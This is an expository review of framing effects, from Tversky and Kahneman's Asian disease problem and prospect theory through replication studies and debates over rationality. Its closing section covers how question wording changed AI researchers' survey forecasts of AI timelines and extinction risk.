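# The framing effect: from the Asian disease problem to AI risk communication

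## The Asian disease problem, prospect theory and the three kinds of framing

A framing effect is a difference in choice or judgement caused by a difference in description. People think better of an operation with a 90% survival rate than of one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two figures are equivalent. A frame is the way someone describes a choice, a fact or an issue, or the way a person conceives of it. Research on frames began in the psychology of decision making and has spread to economics, medicine and political science. Psychologists mostly study equivalence framing, in which the descriptions are logically equivalent. Political scientists more often study emphasis framing, in which the messages stress different considerations and so differ in content. Druckman (2001) gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which a speaker can present as a matter of free speech or of public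 safety.

The best-known case of equivalence framing is the Asian disease problem. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read about lives saved and another about lives lost.

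| Version | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 probability that 600 are saved, 2/3 that no one is: 28% chose it |
| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people will die: 22% chose it | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 that 600 die: 78% chose it |

With 600 lives at stake, saving 200 people means that 400 die, so the two sure options are the same. The gambles are also the same, since "nobody dies" and "600 are saved" describe the same event. All four options save 200 people on average. Yet most students chose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second. Each student saw only one version, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have switched from the sure option to the gamble under the second wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university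 teachers and physicians.

Framing effects violate description invariance, the requirement that preferences stay the same when only the description of the options changes. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) write in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". They treat two descriptions as presenting the same problem if the person choosing would agree, on reflection, that they do. Theorists had disagreed about other axioms of rational choice, but all of them accepted this one, usually without stating it.

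Whether the disease problem passes the test depends on how people read it. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, while the description of the gamble includes both outcomes. The match holds only if readers take the sentence to mean that exactly 200 live and the rest die. The effect can grow, vanish or reverse when experimenters change which parts of the outcomes they mention, according to *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*.

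### Prospect theory

In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products and takes the option with the highest total. Someone who chooses this way may prefer either the sure 200 survivors or the gamble, but the preference cannot depend on how the options are worded.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979 as a description of how people in fact choose. They divided a decision into two phases. First the person frames the problem, which includes settling on a reference point: the outcome treated as neutral, from which gains and losses are counted. Then the person evaluates the options. For an option with outcome x at probability p and outcome y at probability q, and otherwise no change, the overall value is

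V = π(p) · v(x) + π(q) · v(y)

Here v is the value function, which gives the subjective worth of a gain or loss, with the reference point at zero. It is S-shaped, concave for gains and convex for losses, so each additional unit matters less the further one is from the reference point. For example, the step from a $10 gain to a $20 gain feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120. The curve is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property known as loss aversion. The function π turns probabilities into decision weights. An impossible event has weight 0 and a certain one weight 1, but in between, people give small probabilities too much weight and moderate and high ones too little.

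The wording of the disease problem changes the reader's reference point. Someone who reads "200 people will be saved" starts from 600 deaths and counts each survivor as a gain, while someone who reads "400 people will die" starts from no deaths and counts each victim as a loss. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the exponent of the value function at 0.88, so that a gain of x is worth x^0.88. For now, we can assume that decision weights equal the probabilities.

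- **Lives saved.** The sure option is worth 200^0.88, or about 105.9. The gamble is worth 1/3 × 600^0.88, or about 92.8. The gamble has about 0.88 of the value of the sure gain, and the sure gain wins.
- **Lives lost.** The sure option is as bad as 400^0.88, about 194.9. The gamble is as bad as 2/3 × 600^0.88, about 185.6. The gamble is about 0.95 as bad as the sure loss, and the gamble wins.

Loss aversion, a popular explanation of the disease problem, does not affect which option this calculation favours, because in the lives-lost version it multiplies both options by the same factor (2.25 in the 1992 estimates). The preferences come entirely from the curvature of the value function. Its effect is larger in the first version, where the preferred option leads by 12%, than in the second, where it leads by 5%. The students' majority was, if anything, larger in the second version. Decision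 weights help to reduce this mismatch. If people underweight the 2/3 probability that everyone dies, the gamble looks even less bad. With an illustrative weight of 0.6, it would be about 0.86 as bad as the sure loss.

Without the curved value function and the distorted probability weights, people's ranking of the options would not depend on the frame. The effect would also disappear if people translated every problem into one standard form before evaluating it, for example by restating all deaths as numbers of survivors. Tversky and Kahneman observed in 1986 that listeners do something like this with grammar, since they quickly forget whether a sentence was active or passive. People do not do it with choices. Tversky and Kahneman called their theory approximate and incomplete, and it does not readily explain why 28% of respondents gambled in the first version or why 22% refused to in the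 second.

Reference points also affect choices that involve no risk. When American legislators considered letting shops pass on the cost of credit-card purchases, the card industry's representatives asked that the price difference be called a cash discount rather than a credit-card surcharge. The two prices are the same under either name, but customers who see the higher price as normal forgo a gain when they pay by card, while those who see the lower price as normal suffer a loss, which they accept less readily.

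Another of the 1981 problems clearly shows how framing can lead people to choose a worse option. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to make together. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Both choices were made by 73% of people, and together they amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options combine to give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, a larger win or a smaller loss at the same odds. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined options to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one. Combining the options does not settle the disease problem, where, as Tversky and Kahneman conceded, "it is not obvious which preferences should be abandoned".

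### Risky choices, attributes and goals

By the late 1990s researchers had applied the word "framing" to many experiments, with mixed results. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) argued in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* that the results varied because the experiments were of three different kinds, which engaged different mental processes.

The Asian disease problem is the standard example of risky-choice framing. The experimenter describes the outcomes of a sure option and a gamble as gains or as losses and measures how many people choose the gamble. The proposed mechanism is the one from prospect theory described above.

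In attribute framing, the experimenter describes one property of a thing in positive or negative terms and asks people to rate the thing. People often make no choice, and they face no gamble, so prospect theory's account of risk attitudes does not apply. In the standard example, which Sher and McKenzie recount in *Framing Effects*, an encyclopedia entry, people rated minced beef higher when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat". Levin and Lauriola, in *A New Paradigm For Studying The Economic And Behavioral Consequences Of Framing*, describe an earlier study in which people valued "80% lean" beef at 8 cents a pound more than "20% fat" beef. The usual explanation is that "lean" brings favourable associations to mind and "fat" unfavourable ones, and these influence how people judge the meat.

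In goal framing, a speaker tries to persuade people to do something by describing either what they gain by acting or what they lose by not acting. The experimenter compares how many people act after each message. A leaflet on breast self-examination can tell women that those who examine themselves have a better chance of finding a tumour while it is treatable, or that those who don't examine themselves have a worse chance. Both versions recommend the same act, unlike the two wordings of the disease problem, which lead people towards different options. The proposed explanation is that people work harder to avoid a loss than to obtain an equal gain. According to Sher and McKenzie's summary, the most common result is that warnings about not acting persuade better, but later meta-analyses found a difference close to zero.

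Equivalence is also harder to establish in goal framing than in the beef example, where a shopper can check that lean and fat add up to 100%. The two leaflets are equivalent only if each benefit of acting in one appears in the other as a loss from not acting. If one leaflet names a benefit that has no counterpart in the other, readers get different information, and a difference in their behaviour cannot be attributed to wording alone.

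If the three kinds of framing rest on different processes, it makes sense to compare them in the same people. Most framing experiments, including the disease problem, do not allow this, because each participant sees only one wording of one problem and the effect can be measured only as a difference between groups. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) therefore gave 102 people both wordings of all three kinds of problem, in two sessions a week apart. They measured each person's framing effect as the difference between that person's scores under the positive and negative wordings.

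### Surgery or radiation

One of the most famous framing experiments does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some respondents saw how many patients out of 100 were alive at each stage, and others saw how many had died.

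| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation therapy |
|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 alive, 10 dead | 100 alive, 0 dead |
| After one year | 68 alive, 32 dead | 77 alive, 23 dead |
| After five years | 34 alive, 66 dead | 22 alive, 78 dead |

In the figures Tversky and Kahneman gave in 1986, 82% of the 247 people who saw the survival wording chose surgery, compared with 56% of the 336 who saw the mortality wording. The rest chose radiation. Other writers quote a smaller gap for the same experiment, 75% against 58%, probably because it had more than these two versions. The two groups account for only 583 of the 1,153 respondents. McNeil and colleagues also varied whether people knew the names of the treatments and whether they saw life expectancies or cumulative probabilities. Knowing the names and seeing life expectancies each made surgery more attractive, as the survival wording did.

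Popular accounts cite a larger difference, found among the physicians alone, of whom 84% chose surgery under the survival wording and 50% under the mortality wording. Retellings have also changed the experiment. *Puzzle*, an item on the website Statistics.com, describes surgeons who hear only a one-month survival or mortality rate, whereas McNeil and colleagues recruited physicians and gave cumulative figures for up to five years. The physicians' shift of 34 percentage points is somewhat larger than the 26 points for all respondents, which agrees with Tversky and Kahneman's remark that the effect was no smaller in experienced physicians than in clinic patients.

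The treatment choice is hard to fit into the typology because neither option is a sure thing. Surgery carries a 10% risk of immediate death but gives patients better odds of being alive in five years. Radiation is safe during the treatment, but patients are more likely to be dead later. In the disease problem, one option is clearly the risky one, and people are predicted to choose it more often when outcomes are described as losses. Here, surgery is the gamble only if the early risk is the one that counts. On that reading, the result is the opposite of what was predicted, because people chose surgery more often when they read about survival.

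In 1986, Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a drop in the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% looms larger than a rise in survival from 90% to 100%, an explanation that does not require a sure option. The curve from the disease problem can illustrate this if we apply it to numbers of patients. With the exponent of 0.88, surgery's early disadvantage is 5.1 units counted in survivors (100 against 90) and 7.6 counted in deaths (0 against 10). Its advantage at five years is 7.1 units in survivors (34 against 22) and 6.3 in deaths (66 against 78). The long-term benefit therefore outweighs the early risk in the survival wording but not in the mortality wording. This is only an analogy, since in prospect theory itself these numbers are probabilities and belong to π. Still, it suggests that the experiment has at least as much in common with attribute framing, where a label changes how good a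 property seems, as with a choice between safety and risk.

Respondents may also not have understood the two wordings as equivalent. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found that 81% chose surgery under the survival wording and 20% under the mortality wording. Students of medicine and statistics showed the effect too. Several participants complained about the arithmetic because they had read the running totals for surgery (10 dead during treatment, 32 by the end of the first year, 66 by the end of the fifth) as separate groups of deaths, which add up to 108 dead out of 100. The same mistake gives 101 for radiation, so surgery looks like the worse treatment even though it is the better one at five years. The survival wording does not invite this error, because the 68 patients alive after one year are clearly among the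 90 who survived treatment.

Macchi and Zulato then rewrote the text so that readers were right to add the numbers ("22 more", "34 more"). Among 90 students who read this version, 73% chose surgery under the survival wording and 71% under the mortality wording. In a third study, with 430 people and the mortality wording only, 17% chose surgery when the deaths were cumulative and 69% when the deaths were worded as "more". About half of the cumulative group said the numbers were wrong, compared with 11% of the other group.

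This is good evidence that misreading produced much of the effect in Milan, but weaker evidence that it was the only cause in 1982. With 45 students per version, the second study cannot rule out a remaining difference of about 20 points, not far below the original 26. An earlier experiment by Almashat and colleagues (2008) found a framing effect when it listed the deaths interval by interval, though it had only 54 participants. Macchi and Zulato present their account as one possible interpretation.

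Later reviews of medical framing have found mixed results. Gong and colleagues (2013), whose review Macchi and Zulato discuss, found the reversed pattern in choices between treatments, but ratings of drugs and decisions about prevention followed the classic pattern. Ainiwaer and colleagues (2021) examined goal framing in prevention and screening through a meta-analysis of 24 randomised trials of messages about cancer. They found that warnings of loss only slightly increased screening and other detection behaviour in the short term, and had no effect on people's attitudes or intentions.

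Statistical formats seem to matter more, but they don't always give the same information. *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011), a news report from the American College of Physicians, describes a study in which a treatment seemed least beneficial when people saw absolute survival rates and most beneficial when they saw the relative reduction in mortality. Doctors were as prone to this as patients. A relative reduction omits the baseline, so a patient told only that a treatment halves mortality cannot tell whether it falls from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. People in the study decided most accurately when they had absolute survival, absolute mortality and the relative reduction together.

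## Does the effect replicate, and is it an error?

Psychologists usually report the size of a framing effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When participants choose between two programmes, researchers convert the percentages choosing each one to *d*. The original disease problem produced an effect of 1.13, and later studies have mostly found effects about half that size or smaller.

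Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gathers the main estimates. His own 1998 meta-analysis pooled more than 200 effects from over 100 studies, with about 30,000 participants, and found an average effect of 0.31. Such averages can be too high, because journals are more likely to publish statistically significant results. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) therefore reanalysed the data with p-curve, which estimates the true effect from the distribution of the significant p-values alone. The corrected estimate was higher, at 0.52, and Kühberger infers that publication bias has not inflated this literature. That inference may be too quick, because p-curve overestimates the effect when the true effect varies a good deal between studies, as *Conducting Meta-Analyses Based on p Values* (van Aert, Wicherts and van Assen, 2016) showed, and here the estimates ranged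 from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on the task and design.

The first Many Labs project avoids the problem because it reported every sample it collected. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) ran a set of well-known experiments on 36 samples, 25 of them American, with 6,344 participants. They dropped the word "Asian" from the disease problem and put in the name of each sample's own country. The 6,271 people who answered it showed an effect of *d* = 0.60, well below the confidence interval around the original (0.89 to 1.37). Still, 86% of the samples showed a significant effect in the expected direction, and none showed one in the opposite direction. Many samples had only about 100 people, so a few non-significant results are unsurprising. The effect varied between samples no more than chance would predict. Kühberger translates a *d* of 0.60 into a rise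 from 36% to 64%, or 28 percentage points, compared with a shift of 50 points among the 1981 students.

The effect also appears in other large datasets. Kühberger cites a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries that found an effect of about 0.61. Kühberger also cites a study that varied the stakes, probabilities and layout of the problem and still found an average shift of about 26 points. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, includes responses to the disease problem from two separate waves. On a six-point scale from strongly favouring the sure option to strongly favouring the gamble, the average was 2.85 for lives saved and 3.84 for lives lost in the first wave, and 2.83 and 3.76 in the second.

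These results are stronger evidence that framing shifts preferences than that it reverses them. Kühberger gives an invented example in which 10 of 30 people choose the sure option under the gain wording and 3 of 30 under the loss wording. The difference is significant, yet most people gamble in both groups, which prospect theory does not predict. In more than 40 real studies modelled on the disease problem, 63% chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, so on average the majority preference did reverse, but by a small margin.

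Evidence for other kinds of framing is less settled. Piñon and Gambara (2005) estimated effect sizes of 0.44 for risky-choice framing, 0.26 for attribute framing and 0.44 for goal framing, but the later meta-analyses find almost no effect for goal framing. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral judgements and found an effect of 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after they corrected for publication bias.

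*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) also replicated an experiment from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, but not the disease problem. In this experiment, a shopper is about to buy a cheap item and an expensive one, and learns that another branch 20 minutes away sells one of them for $5 less. In 1981, 68% said they would make the trip when the discount was on the cheap item and 29% when it was on the expensive one. Among 7,228 new participants, the figures were 49% and 32%, an effect size of 0.40. This experiment bears less directly on description invariance because the two versions describe different facts. The shopper saves $5 either way, but on a different item.

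### The argument that the effect is an error

That wording changes choices is no longer in serious doubt. To conclude that people are irrational when this happens, one needs three premises:

1. The options in the two versions are equivalent.
2. Readers understand them as equivalent.
3. A rational person's preferences do not depend on how someone describes the options.

The arithmetic supports the first premise if "200 people" means exactly 200. The second premise is more doubtful, because the psychologist David Mandel has argued that readers do not take the number that way. People often use a bare number as a minimum. For example, someone who says "I have $20" may have $25. If readers take the sentences to mean that *at least* 200 people will be saved and *at least* 400 will die, the first sure option is better than the second, so it makes sense to prefer it.

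Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 26% when it was described as letting 400 die. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved from 32 points to 16, but with only about 38 people per version, the reduction was not statistically significant (p = .293). Simmons and Nelson repeated the test in *Exactly* (2013) with about 98 people per version and found a strong framing effect even with the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a yearly classroom demonstration. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose to save 200 for sure and 25% chose to let 400 die for sure. Mandel welcomed the replication but disputed parts of it in a longer reply.

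Two further points count against the "at least" reading as the main explanation. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) otherwise defend people against the charge of irrationality, but they find this explanation implausible for gambles with money, where framing effects also occur. In *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) told participants in capital letters that all numbers were exact, so that $10 could not mean $9 or $11, and the participants still showed framing effects.

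### What the descriptions leave out

A more serious challenge to the second premise is that the problem describes only half of the sure option but all of the gamble. In a 2010 experiment, Kühberger and Tanner left the sure option unchanged and removed half of the gamble's description. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports the original percentages.

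| Description of the gamble | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, as in the disease problem | 30% | 61% |
| Without the "no one" part (e.g. only "1/3 probability that all are saved") | 52% | 48% |
| With only the "no one" part (e.g. only "2/3 probability that none are saved") | 23% | 78% |

The effect vanished in the second row and grew in the third. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with 1,119 Chinese participants. Prospect theory cannot explain the result in the second row, because an outcome in which nobody is saved has a value of zero, so dropping it should not affect people's choices.

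Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by Reyna and Brainerd, explains the effect better. According to the theory, people decide mainly on the gist of the options and use the exact numbers only when the gist does not distinguish them. In the gain version, the choice is between saving some people and perhaps saving none, which favours the sure option. In the loss version, it is between some people dying and perhaps nobody dying, which favours the gamble. Without the "no one" part of the gamble, the gist of both options is "some", and people have no clear preference.

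If the framing effect came entirely from incomplete descriptions, complete ones should eliminate it. Kühberger found in 1995 that the effect disappeared when the sure option stated both that 200 people would be saved and that 400 would not. In a much more thorough study, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou wrote nine descriptions of the options in each frame and paired them in every combination. They tested the resulting 81 versions of the framing comparison on samples of 906 and 521 people. Whether a description mentioned good outcomes, bad ones or both accounted for much of the variation in people's choices, but a considerable framing effect remained after they balanced the descriptions across the two frames.

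The effect remained even when both options were fully described, but only 97 people had seen those versions. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 Americans, 477 of whom chose between complete descriptions, and found the effect again. So part of the classic result comes from comparing sentences that give different information, but the rest occurs even when the information is the same. The second premise therefore still holds in a weaker form.

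### What a speaker's choice of words gives away

A listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent sentences, because speakers do not pick their words at random. Sher and McKenzie use the term "information leakage" for what a listener can reasonably infer from a speaker's choice between equivalent wordings. They argue that a framing effect is irrational only if listeners can reasonably infer the same things from both wordings.

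Their standard example is a glass of water. McKenzie and colleagues summarise experiments, published by McKenzie and Nelson in 2003, in which people were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had started full and been half drained. When people read that someone had described a glass as half empty, they tended to conclude that it had been full before. They drew weaker conclusions from "half full", which makes sense because people usually describe containers by how full they are, so "empty" is more informative.

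Sher and McKenzie (2006) then tested actual behaviour by asking participants to pour half the water from a full cup into an empty one and place either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. People asked for a half-empty cup more often chose the one that had started out full.

A doctor who says that 85% of patients survive a treatment, rather than that 15% die, may likewise be hinting that this is better than usual. A patient who then thinks more highly of the treatment is responding to real information. In an experiment, the wording carries no such information because the researcher assigns it at random, but participants have no reason to stop making an inference that is useful in ordinary conversation.

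Leong and colleagues (2017) tested whether such inferences actually produce attribute framing. They described a basketball player who either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots". One group rated the player's value to a team and, as usual, gave higher ratings after "made". A second group guessed how often a typical player scores, and their guesses were lower after "made". A third group read the full record (40% made, 60% missed) along with one of the second group's guesses. They rated the player higher when the guess came from someone who had read "made", even though they had not seen a one-sided description themselves. In a second experiment, the effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they already knew how often a typical player scores. The wording of a medical treatment still affected them as much as it affected other people.

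Leakage is therefore a good explanation of attribute framing, and it implies that many of these effects are not errors. It does not yet explain the disease problem, in which the sure programme and the gamble are both described by how many people are "saved", or both by how many "die". Leakage could explain the result only if the word "saved" signalled that the speaker favours the sure programme in particular. McKenzie and colleagues, who proposed the leakage theory, acknowledge that nobody has shown this.

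### Can a rational preference depend on the description?

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman drew a conclusion from the disease problem that raises a difficulty for the third premise, which had seemed beyond dispute. On this reading, people may have preferences about the problem as described but none about the bare facts, so there may be no underlying preference for the frame to distort.

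Kahneman saw framing effects as a defect, writing in a biographical essay for the 2002 Nobel Prize that they reveal "a fundamental limitation of the human mind". McKenzie and colleagues start from much the same observation but conclude that it is not a defect. Expected utility theory assumes that preferences are complete, so that for any two options a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If the person is exactly indifferent, adding a cent to one side should tip the balance. People's values are vaguer than that. Someone who thinks a hat is worth between $10 and $20 may have no preference between the hat and $14, and still have none when the offer rises to $15. If they take the hat under one description and the money under another, neither choice is worse by their own standards. Similarly, someone's values may not settle whether saving 200 people for certain is better than a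 one-in-three chance of saving all 600.

The economics paper *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) makes a related point about losses. The 1981 experiment measured how often choices change, but not how much people lose by changing them. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average number of survivors, loses nothing by switching, since all the options save 200 people on average.

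These arguments defend single choices better than combinations of choices. McKenzie and colleagues concede that inconsistent choices can add up to a result that is worse on any view, as in the pair of money gambles where 73% of people ended up with the inferior package. They doubt that such carefully constructed cases are common outside the laboratory. But even if neither programme is better, whoever words the question can still decide which one people choose, so the wording matters for doctors and governments whether or not anyone has made an error.

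The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some framing effects are rational. His example is Agamemnon, who must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon can see the killing as obeying the goddess or as murdering his child. He knows that it is the same act, but each description brings out a different good reason. According to Bermúdez, a rational person facing a conflict of values should be able to look at the choice through both frames, and may therefore evaluate it differently under each.

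Kühberger replies that this does not apply to equivalence framing, because it is much harder to justify preferring a project with a 70% chance of success to one with a 30% chance of failure. His reply seems right, since Agamemnon's two descriptions differ in content. One mentions a divine command and the other a murder, so the case belongs with emphasis framing. McKenzie and colleagues also note that Bermúdez does not explain simple risky-choice effects in this way.

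Tversky and Kahneman left it to the people choosing to judge whether two versions of a problem call for the same answer. In 1984 they wrote that people who had given conflicting answers were typically puzzled and wished to be consistent, but they reported no figures. Frisch (1993) later asked people who had switched, meaning that they answered the two versions of the disease problem differently. In one experiment 69% of them agreed that the two versions should be treated alike, and in another only 47% did. McKenzie and colleagues asked people to rate switching from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable). The average rating was 1.3 among people who had switched and 0.1 among those who had not. Reading arguments for and against description invariance hardly changed either group's ratings. That result depends on how well the researchers phrased the arguments, and they mention another study that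 took a different approach and reached rather different conclusions. Even so, the evidence that people regard their own framing effects as mistakes is weak.

### What makes the effect smaller

Showing people both versions of a problem reduces the framing effect somewhat. In the same experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, each participant answered both wordings in turn, and 71% chose the sure option in the gain version and 55% in the loss version. This gap of 16 points is smaller than the gap of about 28 in the Many Labs data, though the comparison is rough because the McKenzie figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension test. Only about one in five of them changed their answer between versions. With minced beef, 45% of people rated "85% lean" and "15% fat" differently. When the researchers showed participants the two labels side by side and let them revise their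 ratings, 15% of all participants did so, mostly to make the ratings match.

Thinking harder may also reduce the framing effect. Kühberger cites studies in which time pressure enlarged the effect, and one by Almashat and colleagues in which forced deliberation reduced it. The order in which reasons come to mind may also matter. According to query theory, people consider one option and then the other, and the reasons they think of first make it harder to think of later ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Query Theory* (2025), which covers 27 papers on several kinds of decision, found that frames change this order (*d* = 0.34) and that the change accounts for part of their influence.

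Reading the problem in a foreign language may also reduce the framing effect. In *The Foreign-Language Effect* (2012), Keysar, Hayakawa and An found the usual effect when people read the disease problem in their native language, but none when they read it in a language they had learned later. They suggested that a foreign language gives people some emotional distance from the choice.

According to Kühberger's review, numeracy makes little difference to risky-choice framing, even though simple subtraction shows that the two versions are equivalent. Thinking styles, age and personality have small or inconsistent effects. Reyna and colleagues tested 259 certified public accountants and 648 students. Each person answered one gain problem and one loss problem, one about a disease and the other about business. The accountants showed framing effects much like the students', and no smaller ones on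 the business problem. Everyone also took the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. (For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10.) Students with higher scores showed larger framing effects. Reyna and colleagues see this as support for fuzzy-trace theory, in which experienced decision makers rely on the gist of a problem even when they could easily do the sums.

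## How wording changes forecasts about AI and advice from AI

People answering surveys about the future of AI give dates and probabilities instead of choices, and wording affects those answers too. The most thorough test is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports forecasts that 2,778 AI researchers made in the autumn of 2023. Random subsets of the researchers received different versions of many questions, so a large gap between the answers to two versions should come from the questions, not the respondents.

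### Asking for a date or for a probability

In a fixed-years question, researchers estimate the chance that AI will reach a milestone within a given number of years, such as 20. In a fixed-probabilities question, they estimate how many years it will take for that chance to reach a given level, such as 50%. Each researcher answered only one kind of question and supplied three pairs of years and probabilities per milestone. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three pairs and then averaged the curves.

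One milestone was high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who answered fixed-years questions gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years, while those who answered fixed-probabilities questions gave it the same chance within 17 years. The 2016 and 2022 rounds of the survey showed a gap in the same direction.

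*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the gap also appears in the raw answers, so it does not come from the curve fitting. When researchers had to say how long it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years. When they had to give the probability for 20 years ahead, the median was 30%, and it reached 50% only for 40 years ahead.

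The two questions are equivalent for someone with a settled view, because both ask for points on the same curve linking dates to probabilities. The gap between the answers suggests that many researchers had no settled view and worked out an answer on the spot. They may also have taken hints from the question. A researcher asked about 10, 20 and 40 years could infer that the survey's designers think those are the dates worth considering, which would be a case of information leakage, but this is speculation. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. Their published date of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

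### All tasks or all occupations

A second comparison produced a much larger gap. One group of 1,714 researchers forecast when machines would be able to do every task, and another 774 forecast the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because a machine that can do every task can do every occupation.

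Grace and colleagues call this a framing effect only insofar as the two questions refer to the same event, and they give several reasons for doubt:

- Researchers may not think of an occupation as a set of tasks.
- Only the question about tasks told them to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about all occupations, researchers had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their forecasts back.
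- They may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as part of a task.
- They may have thought that employers had to adopt the machines, although both questions said "Think feasibility, not adoption".

The last misreading is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the forecast for occupations as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The two sets of questions differ in so many ways that the 69-year gap cannot all come from swapping one word for another.

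A third way of asking gave an answer close to the one for tasks. In the journal version of the paper (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used researchers' estimates of how far their own area had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years to go, compared with 24 for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. The method does not account for acceleration and covers single research areas, so the result does not show which date is better.

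Readers mostly see only one of the two dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the forecasts. Six gave only the date for tasks, and the other gave both. Adamczewski prefers to pool the two questions, which gives a median of 2073, but concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", as Kahneman suspected of people's preferences in the disease problem. Pooling prevents writers from picking the date they like, but it produces a date that neither group gave.

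### Three questions about extinction

Grace and colleagues also gave each researcher one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species.

| What the question asked about | Researchers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
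| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question describes one way the first could come true, and the third adds a deadline, so either could reasonably get a lower probability than the first, but not a higher one. Yet the second did get a higher probability, as it had in 2022, perhaps because a specific cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. The medians are still close together compared with the gap between tasks and occupations. Adding an example about bias to the survey's definition of AI safety research made no detectable difference to the priority researchers gave such research (*d* = −0.03).

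### Expert timelines in 2026

Newer forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other specialists. The institute also consults superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If they do agree by then, the median expert expects the agreement by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

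The panel's date of 2050 is close to the older survey's 2047, but the questions differ. The panel's definition leaves out physical work, allows the system to cost up to five times as much as human labour, and requires it to be on sale. The 2050 date also assumes that the event happens this century. An expert who held all the median views would give the event an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of happening by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. This expert's overall chance would be only 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and would pass 50% in the late 2050s.

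No large survey has yet published results from repeating the wording tests on when AI will outperform humans. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods (October 2025), Katja Grace wrote that a 2024 round had kept all the versions of the questions and that its results were coming soon. The review from April 2026 still treats the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey.

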